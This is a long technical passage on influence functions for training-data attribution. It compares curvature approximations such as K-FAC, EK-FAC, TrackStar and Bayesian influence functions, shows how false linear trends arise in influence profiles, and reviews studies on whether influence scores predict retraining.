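K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a single weight has an activation of 1 and an output gradient of 3 on one training example, and an activation of 3 and an output gradient of 1 on another. The average squared activation and the average squared output gradient are both 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as their product, 25. But the weight's gradient is 3 on both examples, so the correct curvature is 9. K-FAC would make this weight's contribution to an influence score almost three times too small.

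EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction fixes this kind of error. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, makes another pass through the data to measure the average squared gradient along each one, and uses that as the curvature in place of K-FAC's eigenvalue. For the single weight, this gives 9. With more weights, the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and the correction doesn't change them.

EK-FAC rotates the query's gradient into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus damping, and rotates the result back. The influence score is the dot product of this vector with a training example's gradient. Grosse and colleagues found this about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster, but they measured accuracy against the PBRF, not retraining.

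EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, and Grosse and colleagues applied it only to a transformer's multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately. Their scores therefore omit any influence that acts through the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A newer method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver. This corrects some of EK-FAC's errors but takes hundreds of extra steps per query.

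### Gradient similarity and TrackStar

The option that takes the least compute is *gradient similarity*, which drops the curvature and uses the dot product of the two gradients as the score. It gives the same ranking as an influence function with extremely heavy damping, because the added constant then outweighs every curvature and all directions are divided by almost the same number. The earlier pair of training examples, with undamped scores of 3 and 5, would score 6 and 0.5. Dropping the Hessian can also change the sign of a score. When Koh and Liang dropped it, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7.

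TrackStar, the method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, lies between gradient similarity and a full treatment of curvature. Its purpose is to search a whole pretraining corpus, which requires a compact record of each example's gradient. Fuchs, in *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, goes through the calculation:

1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss.
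2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the training algorithm has already recorded.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is the *gradient autocorrelation matrix* (a different R from the one above).
5. Scale the resulting vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the training example's vector and the query's.

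R is ΦᵀΦ, where each row of Φ is one example's compressed gradient. It is large along directions in which many examples have large gradients, and TrackStar uses it to approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix. Both vectors include a factor of R^(−1/2), so their dot product contains R⁻¹ where the influence formula has the inverse Hessian. For the 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar divides R into 16 blocks of 4,096 dimensions and ignores correlations between them. It can also mix in an autocorrelation matrix computed from the queries, to reduce the weight of features common to all of them, such as a shared question format.

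Scaling the vectors to length 1 prevents long or difficult passages from dominating the results just because their gradients are large. After this scaling, a TrackStar score measures how closely two corrected gradients align and no longer estimates the size of a change in loss. It can therefore help to find candidate examples but can't predict the effect of removing one.

Fuchs tried each step on a small network trained on handwritten digits, checking how often a training image of the same digit as the query scored higher than an image of a different digit. After compression with the type of projection TrackStar uses, it did so 71.9% of the time. Adding the autocorrelation matrix, R, reduced this to 64.1%. R suppresses directions common to many images, and Fuchs suggests that these directions contained useful information about the digit. He offers the experiment only as an aid to intuition.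 A method also does better on this test if it rates images of the same digit as helpful to one another, and Koh and Liang's result on the 7s suggests that they often aren't.

### Measuring what each approximation costs

A fairer test compares scores with the results of retraining. The *linear datamodelling score* does this in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a query.
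3. Predict the effect of each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, then average over queries.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the correct order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Because only the order matters, a method can score well even if all its predictions are half the correct size. The score also depends on more than the quality of the inverse Hessian. Subsets often leave out half the data, so even a method with a perfect inverse would score lower where the effects of examples are not additive.

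Hong and colleagues used this score to test which approximation does the most damage. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8×8 pixels, so that they could compute the full Hessian. For every setting they drew 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and trained 50 models on each subset with different random seeds. Because damping would affect the methods differently, they instead ignored eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value.

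They moved from the full Hessian to K-FAC one approximation at a time, measuring the approximation error and the linear datamodelling score at each step. To measure the error, they multiplied a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and calculated how far the result was from the original gradient. For an eight-layer network, the table gives each step's share of the total increase in error, followed by its share of the total loss in score. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

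| Approximation added | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to one block per layer | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the error and most of the loss in score come from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, the last row of the table. Their figures support this for the error in most settings, though not after 1,000 epochs, when the step from blocks to EK-FAC added more. The figures don't support it for the score, because the last step never accounted for more than 46% of the loss in score at any depth, width or training time they tried.

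The step that adds the most error is often not the one that lowers the score the most. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring interactions between layers added only 8% of the error but caused 47% of the loss in score. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix hardly changed the error but caused 72% of the loss in score. In the a × b model, however, the same replacement corrected a wrong sign. Negative curvature can apparently contain useful information in a partly trained network, even though it makes the formula harder to justify.

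Hong and colleagues' broader finding is more secure. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix generally predicted retraining best, followed in order by the block-diagonal approximation, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences were smaller later in training and larger in deeper networks. This is a reason to prefer EK-FAC to K-FAC, and to be cautious about ignoring interactions between layers in deep models. But the networks were tiny, none was a transformer, and the study did not test other cut-offs for small eigenvalues, which might have changed the order.

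### Sampling instead of inverting

The *Bayesian influence function* avoids the inverse by considering many sets of parameters near the trained model instead of one. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* gives each set of parameters θ a probability proportional to

exp(−total training loss at θ − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²)

Parameters that fit the training data well are more probable, and the constant γ keeps them close to the trained parameters θ₀. Giving a training example z extra weight ε multiplies this expression by exp(−ε L(z, θ)), which makes parameters that fit z well more probable. The rate at which the average loss on a query q changes is then

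−Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

where Cov is the covariance over these parameters. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, extra weight on z lowers the query's loss. With the sign convention for influence scores, the score is the covariance itself.

The a + b model shows how this deals with a flat direction. When γ is tiny, the difference between a and b can vary enormously, but neither the losses nor the prediction depends on it. Their sum has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1/4. The covariance between the loss on the 10 and the prediction is −6 × 1/4 = −1.5, so a second 10 should raise the prediction by 1.5. The classical formula gave the same estimate. Setting γ to 8 halves the effect to 0.75, just as damping of 2 halved it before. (The constant is four times larger because this definition uses the total loss over four data points, not the average.)

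A general result might explain this agreement. If the distribution is approximately Gaussian with covariance (H + γI)⁻¹, the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is the influence function with damping γ. Further terms depend on the curvature of the two losses. The proof does not strictly apply to neural networks, because their flat directions make the Gaussian approximation invalid, so it does not guarantee that the two methods will agree.

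The method estimates the covariance using *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, a noisy form of training. Starting from the trained model, each step moves the parameters down the gradient of a random batch, pulls them back towards θ₀, and adds random noise. The method records the loss on every training example and query along the way, then computes the covariances. The method works with any differentiable architecture, including attention layers. It can also calculate the influence of each token in a training passage on each token in a query, which is impractical with EK-FAC.

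It still requires a choice of damping, since γ is part of its definition. The definition also includes the *inverse temperature*, which controls how strongly the training loss restricts the parameters. Dividing γ by the weight on the average training loss gives the equivalent damping in the classical formula. For the image experiments described below, this is 10,000/200 = 50, whereas EK-FAC's damping was 10⁻⁸.

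Despite that difference, the two methods performed about equally well on images. The March 2026 version of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares them on a ResNet with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers retrained the network on 100 random subsets and repeated the whole experiment five times. The Bayesian method had slightly higher linear datamodelling scores on small datasets, while EK-FAC was slightly ahead on larger ones, within the margin of error. Both did better than gradient similarity, but EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method.

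The scores varied substantially with the random seed, although the methods largely agreed with each other for any one seed. To explain this, the researchers suggest that either the linear datamodelling score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Agreement between EK-FAC and the Bayesian method is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The two methods also disagreed in some individual cases. For a query picture of a lemon, one method gave training pictures of oranges positive influence and the other gave them negative influence.

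The Bayesian method did worse on language. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, each on a random half of a set of Wikipedia text. The linear datamodelling scores were 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the Bayesian influence function. The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings. The method was sensitive to these settings on language, but on images its results were stable across a wide range of them as long as the sampler had settled. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it.

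All three scores are low, and EK-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity is small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.11 to 0.13. On this task, even the best treatment of curvature added little to a plain dot product of gradients.

The strongest argument for the Bayesian method is its speed on larger models. It needs no compute-heavy preparation, whereas EK-FAC must first fit its curvature matrices, which take up 41 GiB of disk space for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With 18 queries and 400 training sequences, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest models. EK-FAC can reuse its matrices across queries, so this advantage would shrink in a study with more of them. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison there covers only the resources each method used, not its accuracy.

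## False linear trends in influence profiles

An *influence profile* is the set of influence scores for one query, arranged along an ordered axis such as an input value, a position in the data or a training step. It can show patterns that are not visible in a ranked list. However, an error in the inverse Hessian can produce a false linear trend. For example, it could make the scores rise steadily with the date of the training documents, leading a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model relies more on recent ones.

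Some straight-line influence profiles are correct. *Regression and Other Stories*, by Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, plots the influence of individual points on a regression fitted to simulated data with eleven inputs from 2 to 12. In a least-squares fit, raising one label (the observed value at an input) changes the slope in proportion to that input's signed distance from the mean input, which is 7 here, so the profile is exactly a straight line. Raising the label at 12 by one unit raises the slope by 5/110, or about 0.045. Raising the label at 2 by one unit lowers the slope by the same amount, and raising the label at 7 leaves it unchanged.

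### How one wrong curvature produces a straight line

Because the influence formula divides by curvature, a curvature estimate that is 200 times too small along one direction makes that direction's term 200 times too large for every training example. This term can outweigh all the others, in which case the profile mainly shows how the training gradients vary along that direction. If they vary linearly along the axis, the profile is a straight line.

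The following constructed example is small enough to check by hand. Fit a line a + bx to five points with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and ask how raising each label by one unit moves the prediction at 0.1. The gradient of the prediction at x is (1, x). With squared error, the curvature is 1 for the intercept a and 2 for the slope b, because 2 is the mean of the squared inputs. Raising the label at x changes the prediction at a query input q by one fifth of

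1/1 + qx/2

For q = 0.1, this expression runs from 0.90 at the leftmost point to 1.10 at the rightmost. The five labels matter almost equally because the prediction near the centre of the data is close to the average label.

Suppose a researcher estimates the curvature from a batch of only two inputs, −0.1 and 0.1. The intercept's curvature is still 1, but the slope's falls from 2 to 0.01, so the second term grows from 0.05x to 10x. The figures below are five times the predicted change.

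| Calculation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query at 0.1, correct curvature | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Query at 0.1, two-input batch | −19 | −9 | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Query at 0.1, two-input batch, damping 0.1 | −0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 2.73 |
| Query at 2, correct curvature | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The undamped error is easy to spot, because raising one label by one unit can't move a prediction in the middle of the data by four units. With damping of 0.1, the estimates are a believable size but still wrong. Raising the label at −2 by one unit and refitting the line increases the prediction at 0.1 by 0.18, whereas the damped profile predicts a decrease of 0.18.

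The damped profile is also exactly 10/11 times the correct profile for a query at 2, which is at the edge of the data. The fitted slope does affect the prediction there, and raising labels on the far side lowers it. So the shape of a profile isn't enough to tell whether its trend is false.

### When the residuals hide the trend

The example uses responses to labels because they show the trend most clearly. An influence score multiplies the response by the training point's residual, and also by the query's residual if the measured quantity is the query's loss. Suppose the five training residuals are 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1, which is possible for a least-squares line, and the query's residual is 1. The correct scores are then 0.90, −1.90, 0, 2.10 and −1.10. The two-input batch gives −19, 18, 0, 22 and −21, which are badly wrong but don't look like a line.

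Dividing each score by the training residual recovers the trend, even with a faulty curvature matrix. Geertsema and Geertsema prove that the link between influence and label response holds for any invertible substitute for the Hessian, as long as both calculations use the same one. The division fails where a residual is zero, but using the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of the loss avoids the problem.

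### Flat directions are not enough

Directions with zero curvature may seem the likeliest cause, since the formula divides by curvature. But if the matrix is a Gauss-Newton matrix computed on all the training data, exactly flat directions can't produce a false trend. For a model with one output, the curvature of this matrix along a direction v is

vᵀGv = average over training examples of c (ψ·v)²

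where ψ is the gradient of the model's output on an example and c is the curvature of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error and logistic loss, c is positive, so no term in the average can be negative. If the average is zero, ψ·v must be zero for every training example. The gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of ψ, so it is zero along v too. With damping λ, the direction contributes 0/λ, which is zero.

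A nearly flat direction can have a large effect on influence scores. With squared error, a curvature of 0.0001 means that output gradients along that direction are typically about 0.01 in size. Dividing 0.01 by 0.0001 gives 100, so a query with a sizeable gradient in that direction will receive large scores. These scores are correct under the formula if the curvature is accurate. A false trend requires a mismatch between the gradients and the curvature they are divided by.

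### Where the mismatch comes from

*Small batches* are the simplest source. Suppose only one training example in a hundred has a nonzero gradient along some direction. A random batch of 100 examples has about a 37% chance of missing all such examples, which makes the estimated curvature along that direction zero. Only damping then limits the scores of examples that do have a nonzero gradient along it. In the line example, this happens when the batch contains only the training input 0. With damping of 0.1, the resulting values are −1.09, −0.09, 0.91, 1.91 and 2.91, an even steeper false trend than the damped one in the table.

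Factored curvature can cause the same mismatch without any sampling error. If a weight's activation and output gradient are both 10 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest, the mean square of each is 1, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 1. But the weight's gradient is 100 on that one example, so its mean square, which is the correct curvature, is 100. EK-FAC corrects this case, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* points out that other errors from the Kronecker approximation remain no matter how much data is used to fit it.

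Rounding can affect flat directions, as it did in the a + b model, but irregular rounding errors only add noise to the profile. Rounding errors produce a line only if they grow steadily along the axis, which could happen if the gradients grow and the errors are proportional to them.

Iterative solvers can distort a profile if they stop too early or use too large a step size. Suppose a solver starts from zero, with the correct curvatures of 1 and 2 and a step size of 0.5. After one step, the profile is 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, which is twice as steep relative to its centre as it should be. More steps would fix this, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that LiSSA must repeat its whole procedure for every vector, which makes it tempting to stop early. With a step size of 1.2, the error is much larger, and the profile's slope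 is about −42 after 20 steps and +59 after 21. This false line appears because the solver diverges in the direction with the *largest* curvature.

Negative curvature can produce a false line even with exact arithmetic. In the earlier example, a model predicts a × b for the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training stops early. The Hessian's curvature along the direction in which a and b rise together changes sign near a = b = 1.155, although the training gradients along it are not zero. When a = b = 1.15, each data point's influence on the prediction falls by about 81 for every unit increase in its value. At 1.16, it rises by about 73. With the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, it rises by 1 in both cases.

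Fisher, Liu and colleagues, in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, prove bounds on the statistical error of influence estimates from finite samples and on the computation that efficient solvers need. They illustrate the results with generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Such bounds can help in choosing a sample size, but they don't identify which profiles contain a false trend.

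### Checking a suspicious trend

The most direct check is to multiply the solver's answer by the full-data curvature matrix and compare the result with the original gradient. In the line example, the gradient of the prediction at 0.1 is (1, 0.1), and the two-input batch gives the solution u = (1, 10). Multiplying u by the correct matrix gives (1, 20), not (1, 0.1). Multiplying u by the faulty matrix gives exactly (1, 0.1), so a small solver error is reassuring only if the matrix is right. The check needs one matrix-vector product over the training data.

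Geertsema and Geertsema ran this kind of check on a digit classifier with about 41,000 parameters, using the exact Hessian. They required a relative error below one in a million and recorded uᵀHu/uᵀu, the curvature along each solution. In the line example, this curvature is 1.99 with the correct matrix but 0.02 with the faulty one.

Varying the damping can show whether a trend depends on a direction of low estimated curvature. The table gives the slope of the profile for the query at 0.1, divided by the profile's value at the central input.

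| Damping | Correct curvature | Two-input batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The relative slope changes by less than a factor of two with the correct curvature, and by a factor of about 90 with the faulty one. However, a real trend can be just as sensitive to damping. Suppose the training inputs are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the query is at 1. The correct profile is steep (−9, −4, 1, 6 and 11) because the prediction depends heavily on a slope that the data barely determine. Damping of 0.1 flattens it to −0.76, 0.08, 0.91, 1.74 and 2.58. Sensitivity to damping is a reason to measure the curvature again, but it doesn't prove that the trend is false.

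Repeating the calculation with different or larger batches tests for sampling error, and repeating it at higher numerical precision tests for rounding error. It helps to change one thing at a time. Geertsema and Geertsema computed label responses for three tabular datasets with the exact Hessian at 64-bit precision, and their R² against refitting was between 0.99 and 1.00. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, an iterative solver and 32-bit precision, R² fell to between 0.93 and 0.96. Because all three changed together, the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Larger batches and higher precision won't remove an error built into a factored approximation, so testing for that kind of error requires a comparison with a different curvature method.

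Comparing the profiles of several queries can also help detect a false trend. If the profiles are nearly proportional, one direction probably dominates them all. This can be legitimate, since the intercept does dominate predictions near the centre of the line. Mirror-image profiles for nearby queries are more suspicious. Queries at −0.1 and 0.1 are almost the same, so their correct profiles are nearly identical. With the two-input batch, however, the profile at −0.1 is 21, 11, 1, −9 and −19, almost exactly the reverse of the profile at 0.1.

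A researcher can also remove the suspect direction from the sum. Removing the slope direction leaves a profile equal to 1 at every input, which is close to correct for the query at 0.1 but badly wrong for the query at 2. The test therefore shows which direction produces the trend, but doesn't show whether the trend is real.

Retraining with a few examples changed provides evidence independent of the influence estimates. The best examples to change are at opposite ends of the axis, where a false trend produces its largest errors. In the line example, raising only the label at −2 and refitting changes the prediction at 0.1 by 0.18, while raising only the label at 2 changes it by 0.22. These two results are enough to reject both faulty profiles.

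Correlation can hide the errors in a faulty profile. For the query at 0.1, the correct and faulty profiles are both rising straight lines, so their correlation and their rank correlation across the training points are both exactly 1, even though the profiles differ in sign at −2. Geertsema and Geertsema instead make random changes to the labels and calculate R² on the resulting predicted and actual changes, without rescaling. Always predicting the average change would give an R² of 0. If each label is equally likely to change, and equally likely to rise or fall by one unit, R² is −196 for the undamped faulty profile and −0.48 for the damped one.

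The retraining must also be precise enough to measure a small effect. Changing one label among a million alters the training gradient so little that stopping the refit slightly early can leave an error as large as the effect. Geertsema and Geertsema therefore started each refit from the trained parameters and used a stricter stopping rule for their dataset of a million examples. In a neural network, a mismatch that remains after careful retraining still doesn't prove numerical error, because Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates can disagree with retraining for several other reasons.

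### Evidence from published work

There appears to be no published report of a false linear trend produced in this way, so we don't know how often the mechanism affects real influence profiles. Numerical error is a recognized problem more generally. Schioppa and colleagues list numerical stability among the assumptions behind influence functions, and *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) attributes its poor results partly to errors in estimating inverse-Hessian-vector products, one of three main reasons it gives. Neither point concerns the shape of a profile.

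The closest published test is in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which plots classical influence over training steps. The model was a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight objects, such as a dog, a cat and a pine. Numerical problems were likely because the network had more parameters than it needed, which gave its Hessian many eigenvalues at or near zero, and because most of the measurements came from before training had finished.

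Lee and colleagues calculated the influence of the dog example with both the damped Hessian and the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, varying the damping from 0.001 to 10 times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. They report that the damped scores show a pattern similar to the one they found by retraining without individual examples. That pattern rises, falls and changes sign during training, and they describe no false linear trend. They would have easily recognized a straight line as an error, but only because retraining had shown them what the profile should look like.

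## Whether influence scores predict retraining

An influence score can be numerically correct and still fail to predict how retraining without the example would change the model. Studies comparing scores with retraining have found everything from close agreement to none. Researchers disagree about whether the scores or the comparisons are at fault.

### Early tests on image networks

Koh and Liang's good result came from a network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether it held for larger networks. They chose a query, removed high-scoring training examples one at a time, and briefly resumed training from the existing parameters. They correlated the predicted changes in the query's loss with the actual changes.

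The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because a network for it is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51, and the Hessian needed damping before it could be inverted. Increasing the network's width from 8 to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the error in the predicted parameter changes was especially large beyond five layers. The largest curvature also rose with depth, which may explain why the first-order step became less accurate. Replacing the exact inverse with LiSSA's estimate made little difference, so the solver was not the main source of error.

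For larger networks, Basu and colleagues removed the 40 training images with the highest influence scores for each test image. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. The last column for each dataset gives the correlation for the highest-loss image when the network is trained without weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, no decay |
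|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With only 40 images, a correlation below about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero, so the ResNet-50 results on MNIST provide no evidence of a relationship. The effect of weight decay is less consistent than the Iris result suggests. It helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it.

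For the small convolutional network, the rank correlation also varied by query, from 0.38 to 0.92. It fell sharply when Basu and colleagues removed images from around the 30th percentile of scores instead of the top. Scores in that range are close together, so small errors can change their order.

Basu and colleagues' largest test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. For each of two queries, they removed the 50 highest-scoring photographs one at a time, and the correlation between influence scores and retraining results was below 0.15 for both. However, training for two more epochs with nothing removed lowered one query's loss by 0.679. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect large enough to distinguish from a change of that size, and they suggested removing groups of examples instead.

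This early result doesn't cover language models. It also relies on continuing training from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues found similar correlations with both procedures, but later work found large differences between them.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues broke the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

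The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones (a warm start). Suppose a model predicts w₁ for input A and w₂ for input B. The correct value for both is 1, and training moves both parameters from 0 to 1. If we delete B, nothing moves w₂, so it stays at 0 after a cold start and at 1 after a warm start. B's influence score is zero for every query, because the model fits B exactly, which makes the gradient of B's loss zero. The score therefore matches the warm start but misses that w₂ ends at 0 instead of 1 after a cold start. Zero is still the correct slope with respect to B's weight, because training would take w₂ to 1 at any weight above zero.

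The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.

The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. Suppose the one-parameter model that predicts the mean of 100 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops training at θ = 3, short of the minimum at 4. If we remove one of the 10s and continue training to the minimum, θ rises to 3.985. The rise comes entirely from finishing the training, since removing the 10 lowers the minimum from 4 to 3.985. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect, because people want to know the effect of the example, not of extra training.

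*Linearization error* comes from following a straight line instead of the curved response function. *Solver error* comes from calculating the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples one at a time. For each deletion, they produced six sets of parameters:

1. Retrain from the original random parameters.
2. Continue from the trained parameters instead.
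3. Add the damping penalty to the training loss.
4. Replace the training loss with one for which the trained parameters are already optimal.
5. Replace the loss and the network's outputs with their local approximations.
6. Calculate the influence estimate with LiSSA and the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

Each part of the mismatch is the average distance between the outputs of two successive models on the training data. The continued runs lasted half as long as the original training. To limit random variation, the cold starts used the same initial parameters and, for the length of the original training, the same batch order.

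| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, strength of concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
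| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The scale of the outputs differs between models, so the useful comparison is within each row. Bae and colleagues conclude that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominate. This is clearest for the warm-start and non-convergence gaps. The proximity gap was tiny for the concrete data, and in one network, AlexNet on MNIST, it was smaller than the solver error. The transformer, the only language model they tested, had much larger linearization and solver errors than the other models.

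Differences in opposite directions can partly cancel, so the distances are not shares of a total. The distances also don't show whether the influence estimates are accurate, because deleting one example may itself change the outputs very little. Checking accuracy requires comparing the estimates with the measured effects.

### The question that the PBRF answers

The replacement loss in step 4 defines the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If θ₀ is the point where training stopped, whether or not it is a minimum, the PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimize

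(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ₀, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input xᵢ. As before, ε is the extra weight on example z, so deletion corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Dᵢ is the *Bregman divergence*, which measures how far the new output y for a training example has moved from the old output y₀. With Lᵢ for the loss on that example as a function of the output,

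Dᵢ(y, y₀) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(y₀) − ∇Lᵢ(y₀) · (y − y₀)

This is the change in the loss minus the change predicted from its slope at y₀. For the squared error ½(y − t)², it simplifies to ½(y − y₀)², which no longer contains the correct answer t, so the model is in effect training on its own earlier predictions. With ε = 0, this training leaves the model unchanged, even if the original training stopped early.

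The term ε L(z, θ) rewards the model for doing *worse* on z when ε is negative. The last term is the damping penalty.

The PBRF for a deletion describes how the trained model would change if we pushed it to do worse on one example while keeping its predictions and parameters close to what they are now.

In the model of the mean that stopped at θ = 3, with no damping, the PBRF for deleting a 10 lowers θ by 7/399, or 0.01754. The influence formula lowers it by 7/400, or 0.01750. Deleting a high number should lower θ, as both do, whereas continued training raised it by almost 1.

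Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the actual changes in test loss on MNIST. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

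The ordinary correlations, which depend on the sizes of the changes as well as their order, were between 0.81 and 0.99 with the PBRF and between −0.55 and 0.45 with retraining from scratch. With 20 deleted examples, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance, so a weak relationship with retraining is still possible. The examples were also chosen at random, whereas Basu and colleagues tested the ones with the highest scores, which may be one reason they found better agreement on some networks.

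Influence scores agree with the PBRF partly by construction, because Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF so that its linear approximation would be the influence formula with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. The high correlations therefore show that the linear approximation and the solver work well, but not that the PBRF is the right target.

Bae and colleagues also continued training from the trained model twice, once on the full data and once without one example, and took the difference between the two runs as the effect of deleting the example. In the model of the mean, this gives 3.985 − 4 = −0.015, which has the right sign and almost the right size. On four datasets, this difference had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with influence estimates, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for a single continued run. The estimates used the Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix. So influence scores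 do predict something about real retraining that starts from the trained model, once the effect of extra training is removed.

Bae and colleagues also varied the training of a multilayer perceptron to see what affects each gap. Wider networks had less linearization error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts of the mismatch. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The estimates therefore better approximated a quantity that was further from the result of ordinary retraining. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error and also widened the warm-start gap.

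### Does an explanation have to predict removal?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually assume, and are not necessarily fragile. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still introduces the method with the usual question of how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a training example.

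Sceptics argue that the PBRF is a poor substitute for retraining, because training a model on an example and then pushing it to do worse on that example is not the same as never training on it. In the model with inputs A and B, B is the only reason that w₂ is 1, yet the influence formula and the PBRF both give zero as the effect of deleting B. Zero is plainly wrong if the question is where the model's answer to B came from.

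On the sceptical view, influence scores help researchers form hypotheses about which changes to the training data would change a model's behaviour, but researchers would still have to test those hypotheses by changing the data and retraining. A reasonable-looking list of influential passages is weak evidence, since a reader can often find a connection between a passage and an output after the fact.

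Bae and colleagues reply that the main uses of influence functions, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, don't usually depend on exact retraining. To test this, they corrupted the labels of 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set, as Koh and Liang had done with spam emails, and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of images by PBRF score included over 80% of the mislabelled ones, and influence functions also did much better than checking images at random.

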